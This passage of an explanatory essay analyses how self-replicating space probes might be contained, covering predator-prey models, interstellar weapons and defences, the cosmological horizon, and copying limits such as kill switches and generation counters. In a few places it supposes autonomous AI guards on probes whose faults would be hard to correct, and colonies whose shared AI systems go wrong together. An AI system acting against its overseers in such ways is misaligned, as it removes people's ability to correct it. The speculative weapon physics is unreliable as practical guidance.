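Prey copy themselves at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the most the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at a rate set by *a*, build new predators from them at a rate set by *g*, and break down at rate *m*. In the basic case *b* is 0.6, *a* is 1.33, *g* and *m* are both 1, and *K* is 20, with time in millions of years.

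The model has 500 stars in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. Forgan linked them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins every star without forming a loop. Probes move only along these links, and fewer probes travel along the longer ones. He started with prey and predators at one star and let them spread.

| What Forgan changed | Values | Result |
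|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every star the same) | basic case | oscillations fade to a steady balance |
| Migration, much lower everywhere | a millionth of the basic rate | 200 to 400 million years to settle, then similar totals |
| Prey copying rate, different at each star | 0.5 to 2 | oscillations continue, mainly every 8.8 million years |
| Most prey a star can support, different at each star | 5,000 to 30,000 | smaller, irregular oscillations |
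| Migration, different at each star | a tenth of the basic rate up to the full rate | stars oscillate at different periods, but the totals for predators and prey share one |

Large numbers of prey survived in every run. Forgan concluded that predators don't explain the absence of probes.

In this model, predators leave survivors because they run short of food as prey become scarce. If we ignore migration, the predators stop increasing when *gR* equals *m*, so the prey settle at *R* = *m*/*g*, or 1,000 per star. That is 95 per cent fewer than the 20,000 there would be without predators. Making the prey copy faster doesn't raise their final number much, because the extra prey mostly feed more predators.

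The prey would fall below one per star only if the predators were 1,000 times better at turning prey into new predators, or broke down 1,000 times less often. Forgan never varied either number, so his result that many prey survive depends partly on the values he chose. The equations also treat populations as continuous, so the prey can fall to a tiny fraction of a probe and still recover, whereas real probes would be extinct.

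Ellery claims more generally that predator and prey populations would oscillate without either dying out. The simplest predator-prey equations do behave this way, but the prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that predators have nothing else to eat.

### Hunters with another source of food

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, dropped the assumption that predator probes can multiply only by consuming prey. A predator descended from an ordinary probe can probably still mine asteroids, so they gave predators a source of growth that doesn't depend on prey. They also let a small share of prey keep mutating into predators.

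The outcome changes if the predators can live on rock, because they then always grow past the fixed number above which the prey decline. The prey soon die out, while the predators multiply about as fast as the original probes would have. Chen and colleagues expect new mutants to replace these predators in turn. Their model leaves out distance, so it doesn't address Wiley's point about catching a front, but it shows that predators can wipe out the replicators at a star both have reached.

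Predator probes are useless for protecting anyone's territory, because the galaxy still fills with machines that turn its raw material into copies. Chen and colleagues found that predators keep themselves in check only if they feed solely on other probes, and these predators leave some of their prey alive.

A police force would need hunters that can live without prey and still stop multiplying. Suppose that they keep a constant number at each star, using local material only for repairs and replacements. In Forgan's equations the prey then decline if *aP* is greater than *b*, which takes more than 450 hunters per star. His own predators settle at about 430. With 900 hunters that didn't starve, 1,000 prey would fall to one in a little over 11 million years. (This is simple arithmetic from his values, which he chose for illustration.)

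Kipping cites Forgan's result as a reason to reject Sagan and Newman's police. But Forgan modelled mutants that live on their prey, and a designed police force needn't depend on prey. Its weakness would be that every hunter has to keep within the limit on numbers through millions of years of replacing itself. If one lineage stops doing so, the result is the runaway growth that Chen and colleagues describe.

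### What the absence of probes can show

Kipping extended Tipler's argument to the whole Universe with a deliberately simple model. Each galaxy has the same small chance per year of starting an "infection", which spreads in all directions at a fixed speed and prevents new observers from arising wherever it reaches. The Universe's expansion slows the infection's progress. In the main case, infections can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

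| Speed of spread | Launches needed to fill half the Universe by now |
|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | one per million galaxies |
| Close to *c* | one per billion galaxies |

Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it.

Kipping's figures also imply how effective containment would have to be, though he doesn't discuss containment in this way. If each galaxy had produced one launch on average, defenders would have had to stop all but one launch in a million at 0.1*c*, or all but one in a billion near the speed of light, for half the Universe to remain untouched. Half would also remain untouched if nobody stopped any launches but they were a million or a billion times rarer. The model depends only on how many replicators escape, so we can't infer from their absence whether launches were rare or defenders stopped nearly all of them.

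Our own existence is even weaker evidence. People could only have evolved somewhere that replicators hadn't already overrun, and a large enough Universe would still have such places even if it were 99.9 per cent full. Kipping accepts that if we reason as though we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist, our existence doesn't favour a nearly empty Universe over a nearly full one.

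He also considers the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If civilisations and launches become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−*k*λ), where λ is the launch rate and *k* is a constant. This number peaks when about 63 per cent of the Universe is full. The rule would also favour universes in which containment works, because more observers survive there, but that is not evidence that any particular defence works.

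Searching for probes gives firmer evidence than our own existence does, but it mostly tests for conspicuous ones. Ellery reports that infrared searches have found no Dyson spheres, the swarms of collectors that would capture most of a star's light, and no galaxy full of them. Freitas argued in a 1983 paper, quoted by Centauri Dreams, that the lack of evidence rules out only a "rapacious, cancer-like" technology that would be easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) likewise proposes that a civilisation might expand without being easy to observe.

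Even a probe in the Solar System could escape notice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests looking for transmissions, waste heat and waste material, but a probe might hibernate for long periods to save energy and limit wear. Ellery thinks asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes. He proposes looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors built from lunar material would leave behind. Such a trace would show that a machine had worked there without consuming the Moon. Further evidence, such as a wrecked probe, would be needed to suggest that a hunter had stopped it.

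## Defending a star system or a larger territory

A police fleet has to find replicators wherever they go, but the people of a settled star system can wait for the replicators to come to them. Whether they could defend themselves depends on what arrives. They would have several chances to stop a probe that has to slow down and find material before it can copy itself, but far fewer to stop a projectile that only has to hit something.

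The main disagreement is over whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Nobody has experience of a war over such territory, so both sides argue from physics.

### What the defenders start with

An attacker has only what it can carry, and braking uses up most of that. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a 30-gram replicator braking from half the speed of light needs a launch mass of 35 tonnes, over a million times its own mass. Defenders can use some of their star's output, which for the Sun is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, for factories, telescopes and lasers long before anyone attacks.

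Braking also makes an attacker easier to see. In a 2026 talk, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He compared a braking invasion fleet to a giant beacon, because it points its exhaust at the people it is meant to surprise, possibly for thousands of years. A single small probe would be much less conspicuous, unless it braked with a magnetic sail.

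A replicator might still land on a remote asteroid. Freitas's 1980 probe needs 500 years to build copies of its 500-tonne replicator. At Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, building one copy in that time would give off only about 3 kilowatts of heat, which is hard to notice among more than a million large asteroids. But the defenders would have 500 years to notice it, and a faster replicator would give off more heat.

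Settlers could also try to deny a replicator raw material by claiming it all first, but they would have to be very thorough. The Solar System's asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. If settlers had claimed all but a billionth of it, the rest would still be enough to build nearly five million of Freitas's replicators. (This and the heat estimate are simple arithmetic.) A replicator could also dismantle a factory instead of an asteroid, so settlement helps mainly by putting somebody close enough to notice the theft and stop it.

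### How much warning they get

The earliest possible warning is the light from the launch. An object that sets out from a distance *D* at speed *v* arrives after *D*/*v*, while the light arrives after *D*/*c*. The defenders therefore have a warning time of

*D*/*v* − *D*/*c* = (*D*/*c*) × (*c*/*v* − 1).

The object's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *m* is its mass and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The table uses both formulas. Its last column is for a launch from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away.

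| Speed | Energy of each kilogram | Warning from 10 light-years | Warning from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 0.11 megatons | 90 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5*c* | 3.3 megatons | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9*c* | 28 megatons | 13 months | 278,000 years |
| 0.99*c* | 130 megatons | 37 days | 25,000 years |

A relativistic projectile needs no explosive and doesn't have to brake. At 0.99*c*, one kilogram carries more than twice the energy of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Armstrong and Sandberg need 35 tonnes to land 30 grams. If an attacker instead threw all 35 tonnes at a target, the mass would hit at 0.5*c* with the energy of about 116,000 megatons of TNT.

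These warning times depend on somebody seeing the launch and understanding it. In a busy galaxy, one more launch might not stand out, and a cold projectile gives off very little light in flight.

### Stopping a projectile

Wiblin's main argument for defence is that defenders can make a projectile miss by giving it a small sideways push early enough, without having to destroy it. Space is so empty that the deflected projectile will probably never hit anything else. The push takes little energy compared with what the attacker must use to accelerate the projectile.

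*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's physics, objects that the push needed to deflect a projectile is not so small. It considers a million-tonne projectile travelling at 0.9*c*, first engaged one light-hour from the target, and estimates that moving it 100 km off course takes about 10²⁰ joules. But launching the projectile took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly a million times as much, so the objection leaves the defender's advantage almost intact.

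A late sighting is a bigger problem. At 0.9*c* the projectile covers the last light-hour in 67 minutes, but its light takes 60 of those minutes to reach the target. If the defenders fire a laser at once, the beam reaches the projectile three and a half minutes before impact. At 0.99*c* the beam reaches it 18 seconds before impact. A laser already stationed a light-hour out can push the slower projectile for the whole 67 minutes, about 19 times as long, so it needs to give the projectile only a nineteenth of the sideways speed. Stationing lasers in advance therefore matters at least as much as having a star's power.

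The attacker can also make the defenders aim more often by splitting the million tonnes into a billion one-kilogram pieces, each with 28 megatons of energy. To deflect them all within 67 minutes, the outer lasers would have to hit 250,000 every second.

Dust may work better against so many targets, because nobody has to aim it. Wiblin suggests spreading it along the likely approaches, and Jordan Stone, who writes about risks to civilisations that span a galaxy, suggests debris fields around star systems. If a one-kilogram projectile hit a one-milligram grain at 0.9*c*, the collision would have the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT, easily enough to wreck the projectile. The projectile's remains would still be moving at nearly the same speed, but would spread out before they arrived.

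A rough calculation suggests that a settled system would have enough material for this. Suppose that the dust forms a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, and that each projectile has a cross-section of 100 square centimetres. For only one projectile in a million to get through untouched, each must hit 14 grains on average. The dust would weigh about 4 × 10²⁰ kg, roughly two fifths of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The attacker could respond with thin rods, since a rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre would hit a grain only about one time in eight. The defenders could then grind the dust into microgram grains, which would provide a thousand times as many grains for the same mass, each still hitting with the energy of 28 kg of TNT.

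### Lasers and moving targets

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Wiblin imagines a civilisation that focuses 10³⁵ watts from a whole galaxy on one planet in the next galaxy. He says this would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds, though by his figures it would take about a millisecond.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) points out that generating the energy isn't enough, and that most intergalactic weapons fail at delivering it. A laser beam spreads out as it travels. At a distance *L*, light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width *A* makes a spot with a radius of about

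1.22 × λ*L*/*A*.

Millidge thought apertures thousands of kilometres wide would be large enough. With infrared light of one micrometre, an aperture 1,000 km wide in Andromeda would make a spot here with a radius of 29 million km. Focusing the beam on a few hundred kilometres would take an aperture about 100 million km across, two thirds the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The unsigned critique is right that Millidge's apertures are far too small, but its figure of 100 billion km or more is at least a thousand times too large for a spot of that size.

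If all 10³⁵ watts went into the badly focused 29-million-kilometre spot, the Earth would still catch about a twenty-millionth of the power, enough to tear the planet apart in several hours. At a shorter range of 10 light-years, the 1,000 km aperture would focus the beam to a spot only 115 km in radius.

The better protection is to move. An attacker 10 light-years away sees where a target was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second in a direction the attacker can't predict, it could be anywhere within about 630,000 km of its expected position, ignoring the pull of nearby stars and planets. Covering that area would take 30 million shots. From Andromeda, the aim would be 5 million years out of date and the area vastly larger.

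Wiblin therefore recommends that a cautious civilisation spread its people over billions of mobile habitats with randomly changing orbits. According to the critique, they would still give off as much waste heat as before, so an attacker would know they were there, if not exactly where to shoot. A planet can't easily change its orbit, and Wiblin thinks humanity is now about as exposed as it could be, with nearly everything it has on one predictable target. He takes the lack of any attack as evidence that no hostile civilisation commands a galaxy near ours, but our survival is only weak evidence of this, as it is about replicators.

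### Concentrating on one target

Defenders have to protect every place they want to keep, because attackers choose where to strike. If help can't arrive in time, each system has to survive on its own, and it usually can't. If a system has 37 days of warning, a neighbour four light-years away won't hear about the attack until years after it is over.

Suppose that stopping a projectile takes a millionth of the resources needed to launch it, and that each system devotes a thousandth of its yearly output to defence. An attacker then has to use a million times the resources that its target devotes to defence, which is the entire yearly output of 1,000 systems. A single system couldn't do that in a year, but an attacker that already held thousands of systems could. This is Bostrom's rule that a sea beats an island, and the number of systems the attacker needs depends on how few resources defence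 takes compared with attack.

A patient attacker might not need so many systems. It could launch projectiles over 1,000 years, slow ones first and faster ones later, so that they all arrive together. The defenders could also spend those 1,000 years adding lasers and dust, if they knew they had to.

Wiblin concludes that conquest would use more resources than it could gain, so even a paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips) would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. That is plausible between galaxies but less certain between nearby stars, where an attack could be worthwhile even if attacking takes far more resources than defending. The attacker in the last example would use 1,000 years of one system's income to win a system that might produce income for billions of years.

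The calculation also depends on the attacker wanting a net gain. Mindless replicators would keep attacking regardless of their losses. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that wants only to reduce suffering and might attack a neighbour to stop it from using its resources in a way that causes pain.

An attacker that wants the territory eventually has to land replicators there, because bombardment alone can't capture it. Wiblin expects the attacker to slip them in while the bombardment is destroying the defenders' sensors. Once inside, the replicators could attack at much shorter range. The defenders therefore need enough spare sensors and patrols to keep finding small outbreaks while losing some of each.

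Distance strongly affects whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Sandberg thinks that attackers have it in Earth orbit, where everything is close and fast, and that defenders gain it as people spread out. Better engines might then make each solar system easy to reach again, but distance would favour the defenders once more at the scale of a galaxy or beyond. Wiblin's scenario involves two galaxies of equal strength. According to the critique, assuming equality nearly guarantees the result, although defence would probably still win at that distance. Replicators spreading through one galaxy, however, would mostly meet new settlements a few light-years away, which is about the worst case for the defenders.

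### Getting there first

If mature settlements are hard to dislodge, the surest way to keep replicators out of a system is to occupy it before they arrive. Wiblin expects a land grab lasting a few million years to determine almost entirely how the universe is divided in the long term, with each galaxy then belonging to whoever reached it first.

A small difference in speed would matter enormously. Suppose that two civilisations start 1,000 light-years apart at the same time, and that each keeps whatever it reaches first. If they are equally fast, they meet halfway and each takes half of space. If one is twice as fast, it goes around the other and encloses it in a ball with a radius of about 670 light-years. Even a 10 per cent advantage limits the slower side to a radius of about 5,200 light-years, in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. (This is simple geometry and not a published result.)

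Starting late does less damage than expanding slowly. If both sides expand at 0.1*c*, starting 1,000 years late moves the border 50 light-years closer to home. Civilisations would therefore have good reason to devote a lot of resources to expanding faster.

A race to keep territory away from replicators could produce settlers who behave much like replicators themselves. The economist Robin Hanson described how this could happen in his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". The colonists at the edge of an expansion are the descendants of those who left earliest and travelled fastest, whatever else they valued. If a colony stops to build something worthwhile, others overtake it. Selection at the frontier therefore favours colonists who turn what they find into more and faster ships and abandon what remains.

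It is unclear how much they would burn. Each kilogram needs 39 times as much energy to reach 0.99*c* as to reach 0.5*c*. Reaching 0.999*c* takes three and a half times as much as reaching 0.99*c*, and saves only about a month on a 10-light-year trip. But Armstrong and Sandberg's whole fleet would need only hours of the Sun's output. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists this race among the main dangers of uncontrolled settlement, but doubts that anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to waste it. The loss seems most serious if each colony repeats the race with heavier ships.

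Hanson's later "grabby aliens" model also begins with a land grab. As Sandberg describes it, some civilisations expand and prevent new ones from arising where they have spread, until they meet each other and have settled all of space. This would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, since a species like ours would have no empty place to evolve later. The model assumes that borders stay fixed once two civilisations meet. This presupposes defence dominance, so the model can't count as evidence for it. If borders moved, the same early history could lead to endless war.

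### Guarding what nobody is using

A defender might want to own resources without using them yet. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might be asleep, saving their resources until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The universe cools as it expands, so a civilisation that waited long enough might do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy.

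A sleeping civilisation is an ideal target for replicators, because it has left its resources untouched. It therefore needs automatic guards that will stop anyone else from taking them. At the expected rate of cooling, the full wait is more than a trillion years, nearly 90 times the present age of the universe. The guards have to be cheap as well as reliable. If they used only a trillionth of the stored resources each year, about 70 per cent would be gone by the time the sleepers woke. (Both figures are simple arithmetic.)

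Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilisation may have no reason to sleep, because it can get rid of the entropy from its computing as efficiently now as later, by moving it into surroundings that are not yet fully disordered. Even if they are right, anyone who sets aside territory for later still has to guard it. The guards need enough freedom and firepower to destroy a replicating fleet without waking their owners, so a fault in them would be hard to correct.

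### One hostile colony

Stone's vulnerable universe hypothesis is that a single space colony might be able to destroy all the others, by releasing self-replicating weapons or perhaps by doing something worse with physics that nobody yet understands. Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but every independent colony is another place where somebody might do this, on purpose or by accident.

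The numbers grow quickly. Suppose that there are 100 billion settled systems, each with one chance in a trillion per century of starting such a disaster. The chance that one of them does so within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over a billion years, each system's chance would have to be below one in 10²⁰ per century. (This is simple arithmetic and treats the systems as independent.)

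Stone thinks replicating weapons may be one of the easier dangers to resist, unless their makers release them in uninhabited space and they grow powerful before they attack. In an earlier version of the argument, Stone expected attackers to win, because a probe that can study a defence can redesign itself to defeat it. One reply was that an advanced civilisation would watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they had built anything dangerous. Stone now thinks physics probably favours the defenders, by an unknown margin.

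The exception for empty space is important because a neighbour could easily miss replicators consuming an unsettled system. Starting with one 500-tonne machine, they could convert an asteroid belt like ours in 52 doublings, which would take 26,000 years at 500 years per doubling or 52 years at one year per doubling. The heat they gave off during the last doubling would equal only about 2 parts in 100 million of the star's light output at the slow rate, and about 1 part in 100,000 at the fast rate. (Both figures use Drexler's 100 megajoules per kilogram.) The defenders would then face an entire asteroid belt's mass of replicators instead of a few probes worn by a long journey, so they need at least a sentry in every system they haven't settled.

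Defence dominance can make this problem worse, because it also protects hostile colonies. Forethought points out that the rest of the galaxy might be unable to conquer a colony that was causing enormous suffering or preparing something that would destroy its neighbours. Punishment afterwards would be slow, because other galaxies might not learn of the crime for millions of years, and each might leave the response to the others. Forethought therefore wants every probe to carry an AI guard that prevents such acts on the spot.

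Some of the weapons on Stone's list could easily destroy a territory that is very hard to conquer, so the difficulty of holding territory would no longer matter. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of empty space. If it is possible and somebody triggered it, a bubble with different physics would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it coming, and its makers would gain no territory from it.

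Stone accepts one strong objection, that colonies might be less independent than Stone assumes in the arithmetic. Advanced civilisations may come to agree on what matters, or at least on not destroying everything, and colonies that run similar AI systems might behave alike. Agreement on good values would greatly lower the risk, but if the AI systems shared a serious flaw, many colonies would go wrong together.

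### The cosmological horizon

The cosmological event horizon is the one barrier that no replicator, projectile or bubble can cross. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light that leaves here today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 to 17 billion light-years away. About 95 per cent of the observable universe, by volume, already lies beyond that distance.

If a front of replicators always moves at a speed *v* relative to the galaxies around it, it can never get farther than *v*/*c* times the distance light can reach. At half the speed of light, it could get about 8 billion light-years away and cover an eighth of the volume light can reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could cover only a thousandth of that volume. (These figures are simple arithmetic, using today's distances.) Anything that permanently slows replicators down therefore keeps some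 galaxies out of their reach forever.

The horizon completely protects anyone beyond that distance, at least from replicators that start here and now. Anyone closer to the replicators' origin has no such protection until the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Sandberg says that even vacuum decay would be only a local problem for this reason, although "local" here includes every galaxy people could ever visit.

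The expansion of the universe will create more barriers of this kind over time. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and a few dozen smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, but it doesn't hold the Local Group to its neighbours. In something like 100 to 150 billion years, the neighbouring groups will also have moved out of reach. A defence between groups of galaxies would be needed only until then. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off at that point, since a disaster in one isolated region could no longer spread to another. That region would still be lost, and nobody outside could rescue the people in it.

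All this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The expansion also doesn't protect defenders in the same galaxy group as the replicators. The Milky Way and Andromeda are moving towards each other, so expansion will never put one out of reach of replicators that hold the other.

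## Copying limits and on-board gatekeepers

The expansion of the universe protects only people far from where the replicators start. For everyone nearer, the easiest place to stop an outbreak is inside the machine, as it copies itself. Engineers have proposed machines that need outside help to copy themselves and machines that count their generations and stop copying at a set limit. For probes that carry settlers to other stars, the newest proposal is an AI guard on board.

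### Machines that need outside help

Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries a tape that describes the whole machine. Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture replaces the tape with a central computer that transmits building instructions for the machines to carry out. A machine that drifts out of range stops copying itself because it has no description of what to build. The machines also store no blueprint that could be miscopied, which makes evolution much harder.

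The transmitter is the weak point, because anyone who captures it commands every machine that receives its signals. Anyone who records the broadcast might also replay it later. The Foresight Guidelines therefore recommend encrypted instructions. Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines also suggest giving machines termination dates, keeping audit trails of what each system has copied, and running the control signals through the whole device so that a broken-off part cannot work alone.

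Broadcasting suits a factory much better than a fleet of probes. A probe 10 light-years away that must request permission to copy itself waits 20 years for the answer, and one on the far side of the galaxy could wait 200,000 years. A continuous broadcast removes the wait, but an order to stop still takes 10 years to reach the first probe and could take 100,000 years to reach the second.

The other simple method is to make the machine depend on a material that only its owners can supply. The most detailed version is Ellery and Eiben's design in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* for a self-replicating machine made almost entirely from lunar rock. It also needs salt, which has to come from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Its tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid metal mined at the lunar south pole. Withholding either the salt or the metals would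 work as a kill switch. The machines need salt to make clear glass, silicone and the magnets for their motors, and they need the metals to make the motors, tool steel and the cathodes in their vacuum-tube electronics.

A shortage of material has an advantage over any software limit, because no copying error can create sodium. If each machine has enough salt for *k* more copies when the supply stops, the population can grow at most (*k* + 1)-fold, however fast the machines copy themselves. The limit fails only if the machines find another source or a variant learns to do without the salt. Ellery and Eiben try to prevent such learning by freezing the machines' neural networks before the machines leave the factory, and by letting the machines receive messages but not send them.

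They also considered the strictest control, making all the replicators in one central factory, but rejected it as impractical because it would give up the exponential growth that makes replicators attractive. Their kill switches would also limit growth, though less severely, because the supply depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. The salt switch also would not work on Mars, and neither supply could be delivered to a probe at another star.

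### Counting generations

A probe needs a limit it can carry with it. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) borrows one from living cells. A human cell can divide about 40 to 60 times, a cap called the Hayflick limit. Each division shortens the telomeres, repetitive stretches of DNA at the ends of the chromosomes, and the cell stops dividing when they become too short.

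Ellery's machine keeps its blueprint in magnetic core memory, an old technology that resists radiation and that the Apollo guidance computer used. A tail of blank memory cells leads into the blueprint, with one cell for each generation that the designer allows. The machine copies itself in four steps:

1. It physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it will build in this generation, normally two.
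3. It builds blank memory for the offspring, with a tail of the new, shorter length.
4. It copies the blueprint into that memory.

A machine with no tail left cannot start copying itself. Ellery prefers removing a real cell to lowering a stored number because a physical change is more robust.

If every machine builds two offspring and survives, the population triples in each generation. Thirteen generations produce about 1.6 million machines, which Ellery considers suitable for the Moon. Twenty-four produce about 280 billion, or roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. (Ellery gives 424 billion, apparently by counting surviving machines again in each generation.) A 24-generation limit would stop the probes from multiplying further once they had spread, but it would not protect any star system from their arrival.

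Ellery expects trouble with the second counter. If it sticks, a machine can keep building offspring without using up more of its tail, and if the offspring inherit the fault, the cap no longer limits copying. Ellery compares this to cancer, which is the best evidence of how a copying limit fails in practice. By Ellery's figures, 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours contain active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the rest lengthen them in another way. Cells therefore have at least two ways around the limit, and natural selection inside the body favours any cell that acquires one.

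A designer could avoid the second counter by allowing only one offspring per generation. Ellery objects that reaching the same population would then take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. But if a machine builds its two offspring one after the other, 13 generations take as long as 26 single builds, so the simpler design is faster. The second offspring saves time only if the machine can build both at once, or if each journey to a new site takes at least about 70 per cent as long as a build. The riskiest part of the design may therefore be unnecessary on the Moon. This comparison is simple arithmetic, not Ellery's.

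Ellery adds a last layer, a stored computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third offspring in one generation. The virus could set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero, but thin whiskers of metal sometimes grow between electronic parts and might reconnect them. Ellery therefore wants the virus to turn each network into one that can only output its own settings. This safeguard works if the machine's offspring counter reaches three, but a counter stuck at one would never trigger the virus unless the virus had its own way of counting.

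Freitas and Merkle expect that replicators would also wear out after making a certain number of copies. This limits how many copies each machine can make, but the population can still grow. If every machine builds two copies and then breaks down, the number of working machines still doubles in each generation.

### How rarely the cap has to fail

A cap on copying must work in every copy it allows. A cap of 40 doublings permits about 10¹² copies. If each copying has a chance *p* of producing a machine without a working cap, the chance of at least one such machine is about 10¹² × *p*. Keeping that chance near 1 per cent requires a *p* of about 10⁻¹⁴. A failure rate of one in a billion would be excellent for most manufactured goods, but here it would produce around 1,000 machines without a working cap.

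A trillion (10¹²) of Freitas's smallest replicators weigh about two milligrams, while a trillion copies of his 500-tonne space replicator weigh as much as an asteroid about 75 km across. In both cases a single machine without a copying limit can start the growth again, so the failure rate has to be equally low.

Two independent counters would relax the requirement a great deal, but less than one might expect, because a machine that loses one counter passes the loss on to its descendants. The remaining counter then has many more chances to fail in the same line.

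| Cap | Copies allowed | Highest failure rate with one counter | Highest failure rate for each of two counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doublings | 1 million | one in 100 million | one in 45,000 |
| 30 doublings | 1 billion | one in 100 billion | one in 1.8 million |
| 40 doublings | 1 trillion | one in 100 trillion | one in 65 million |

The table allows a 1 per cent chance of one uncapped machine. The figures are simple arithmetic, not published estimates, and assume that the two counters fail independently. Lowering the cap makes the single counter's task about 1,000 times easier for every ten doublings removed.

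Ellery and Eiben reason similarly about errors in the blueprint. They say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in 10⁹, but that a population of a million machines needs about one in 10¹⁵. A larger population may need an even lower rate. If the instructions for building the counter take up 1,000 bits, a trillion copies made at one error per 10¹⁵ bits would have about one error between them in those instructions, although not every error would disable the counter.

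Error correction can do much better than this. Ellery and Eiben suggest carrying five copies of the blueprint, as the Space Shuttle carried five computers, and taking a majority vote on each bit. A bit then comes out wrong only if at least three copies of it are wrong. If each copy is wrong one time in a million, that happens about once in 10¹⁷. But Ellery's core memory holds only about a million bits per cubic metre, so five copies of a billion-bit blueprint would fill 5,000 cubic metres, or two Olympic swimming pools. Voting also doesn't protect against a fault in the circuit that counts the votes, or against a designer's mistake that appears in all five copies.

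### Errors that end a lineage

Copying errors can also help the defender. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that they explain why no probes from distant civilisations have reached us. No machine makes its components with perfect accuracy, and each generation's errors feed into the next. Kowald argues that when resources and lifespans are finite, the best probe design always leads to an error catastrophe, in which errors accumulate until replication breaks down.

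The dangerous error in the last example disables only the machine's cap, whereas Kowald's errors stop the machine from working. Both can occur in the same population. In a simple model, whether the population grows or collapses depends on the error rate and the length of the blueprint. Suppose that each machine builds two copies before it wears out, and that any error in the blueprint is fatal. The line dies out unless more than half of the copies are perfect. With an error rate *R* per bit and a blueprint of *L* bits, the share of perfect copies is e^(−*RL*), so the line grows only if *RL* stays below 0.69.

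For a billion-bit blueprint, at the routine rate of one error in 10⁹ bits, only 37 per cent of copies are perfect and the line dies out. At one error in 10¹⁵, all but about one copy in a million are perfect and the line can continue almost indefinitely. (These figures are again simple arithmetic.) In this model, whether an error catastrophe occurs depends on how much error correction the builder installs, and a builder who wants the probes to spread has a strong reason to install plenty.

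Kowald's argument covers hardware as well as blueprints, and hardware is harder to correct because a slightly inaccurate tool makes a worse one, which no voting circuit can fix. But a machine can measure its parts against something that doesn't drift, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. Ellery notes that bacterial lines continue indefinitely without ageing, through continuous repair. Bacteria also have finite resources and lifespans, so it is hard to see why the catastrophe should be universal.

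Defenders near the source could not rely on a copying limit, because Kowald makes an exception for solar systems close to the probes' makers. Those systems matter most for containment.

A designer might still make errors fatal on purpose. Ellery and Eiben mention machines that stop working after any mutation, so that a mutated line could not escape its limits. The encrypted blueprints in the Foresight Guidelines have the same purpose. Ellery and Eiben are sceptical of the weaker option of letting replicators learn or evolve within limits, and they call partial control more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control.

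### Safeguards that a builder can leave out

These methods work well against accidents, because a machine that escapes by accident still has its safeguards, but they don't stop somebody from building a replicator without safeguards. Leaving out the limit on copying even makes the machine simpler. Freitas says that a safe version of a technology does not rule out a dangerous one.

A thief who wants to free a safe machine would find some designs much easier than others:

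| Safeguard | What an accidental escapee lacks | What a thief would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | a blueprint | add a blueprint and a computer to read it, or take over the transmitter |
| Supplied material | an essential ingredient | find another source, or redesign every part that uses it |
| Generation cap | cells in its tail | replace the tail or bypass the counter |

The capped machine is the most tempting target because it already has everything a free replicator needs. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication by itself is a poor measure of how easily a machine could run away or be hijacked. A better measure is probably the number of changes needed to turn the machine into a free replicator.

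The Guidelines rely mainly on incentives to stop builders from omitting safeguards. Companies that comply would pay less for insurance, and those that refuse would have less access to patents and markets. These incentives might persuade a manufacturer but would not affect somebody who wanted a weapon. Governments have done little to address this. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, including their release into the environment. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

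In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery doubted that grey goo was realistic, but said people ask about uncontrolled replication more than anything else. The counter is partly meant to show them that engineers are working on the problem.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

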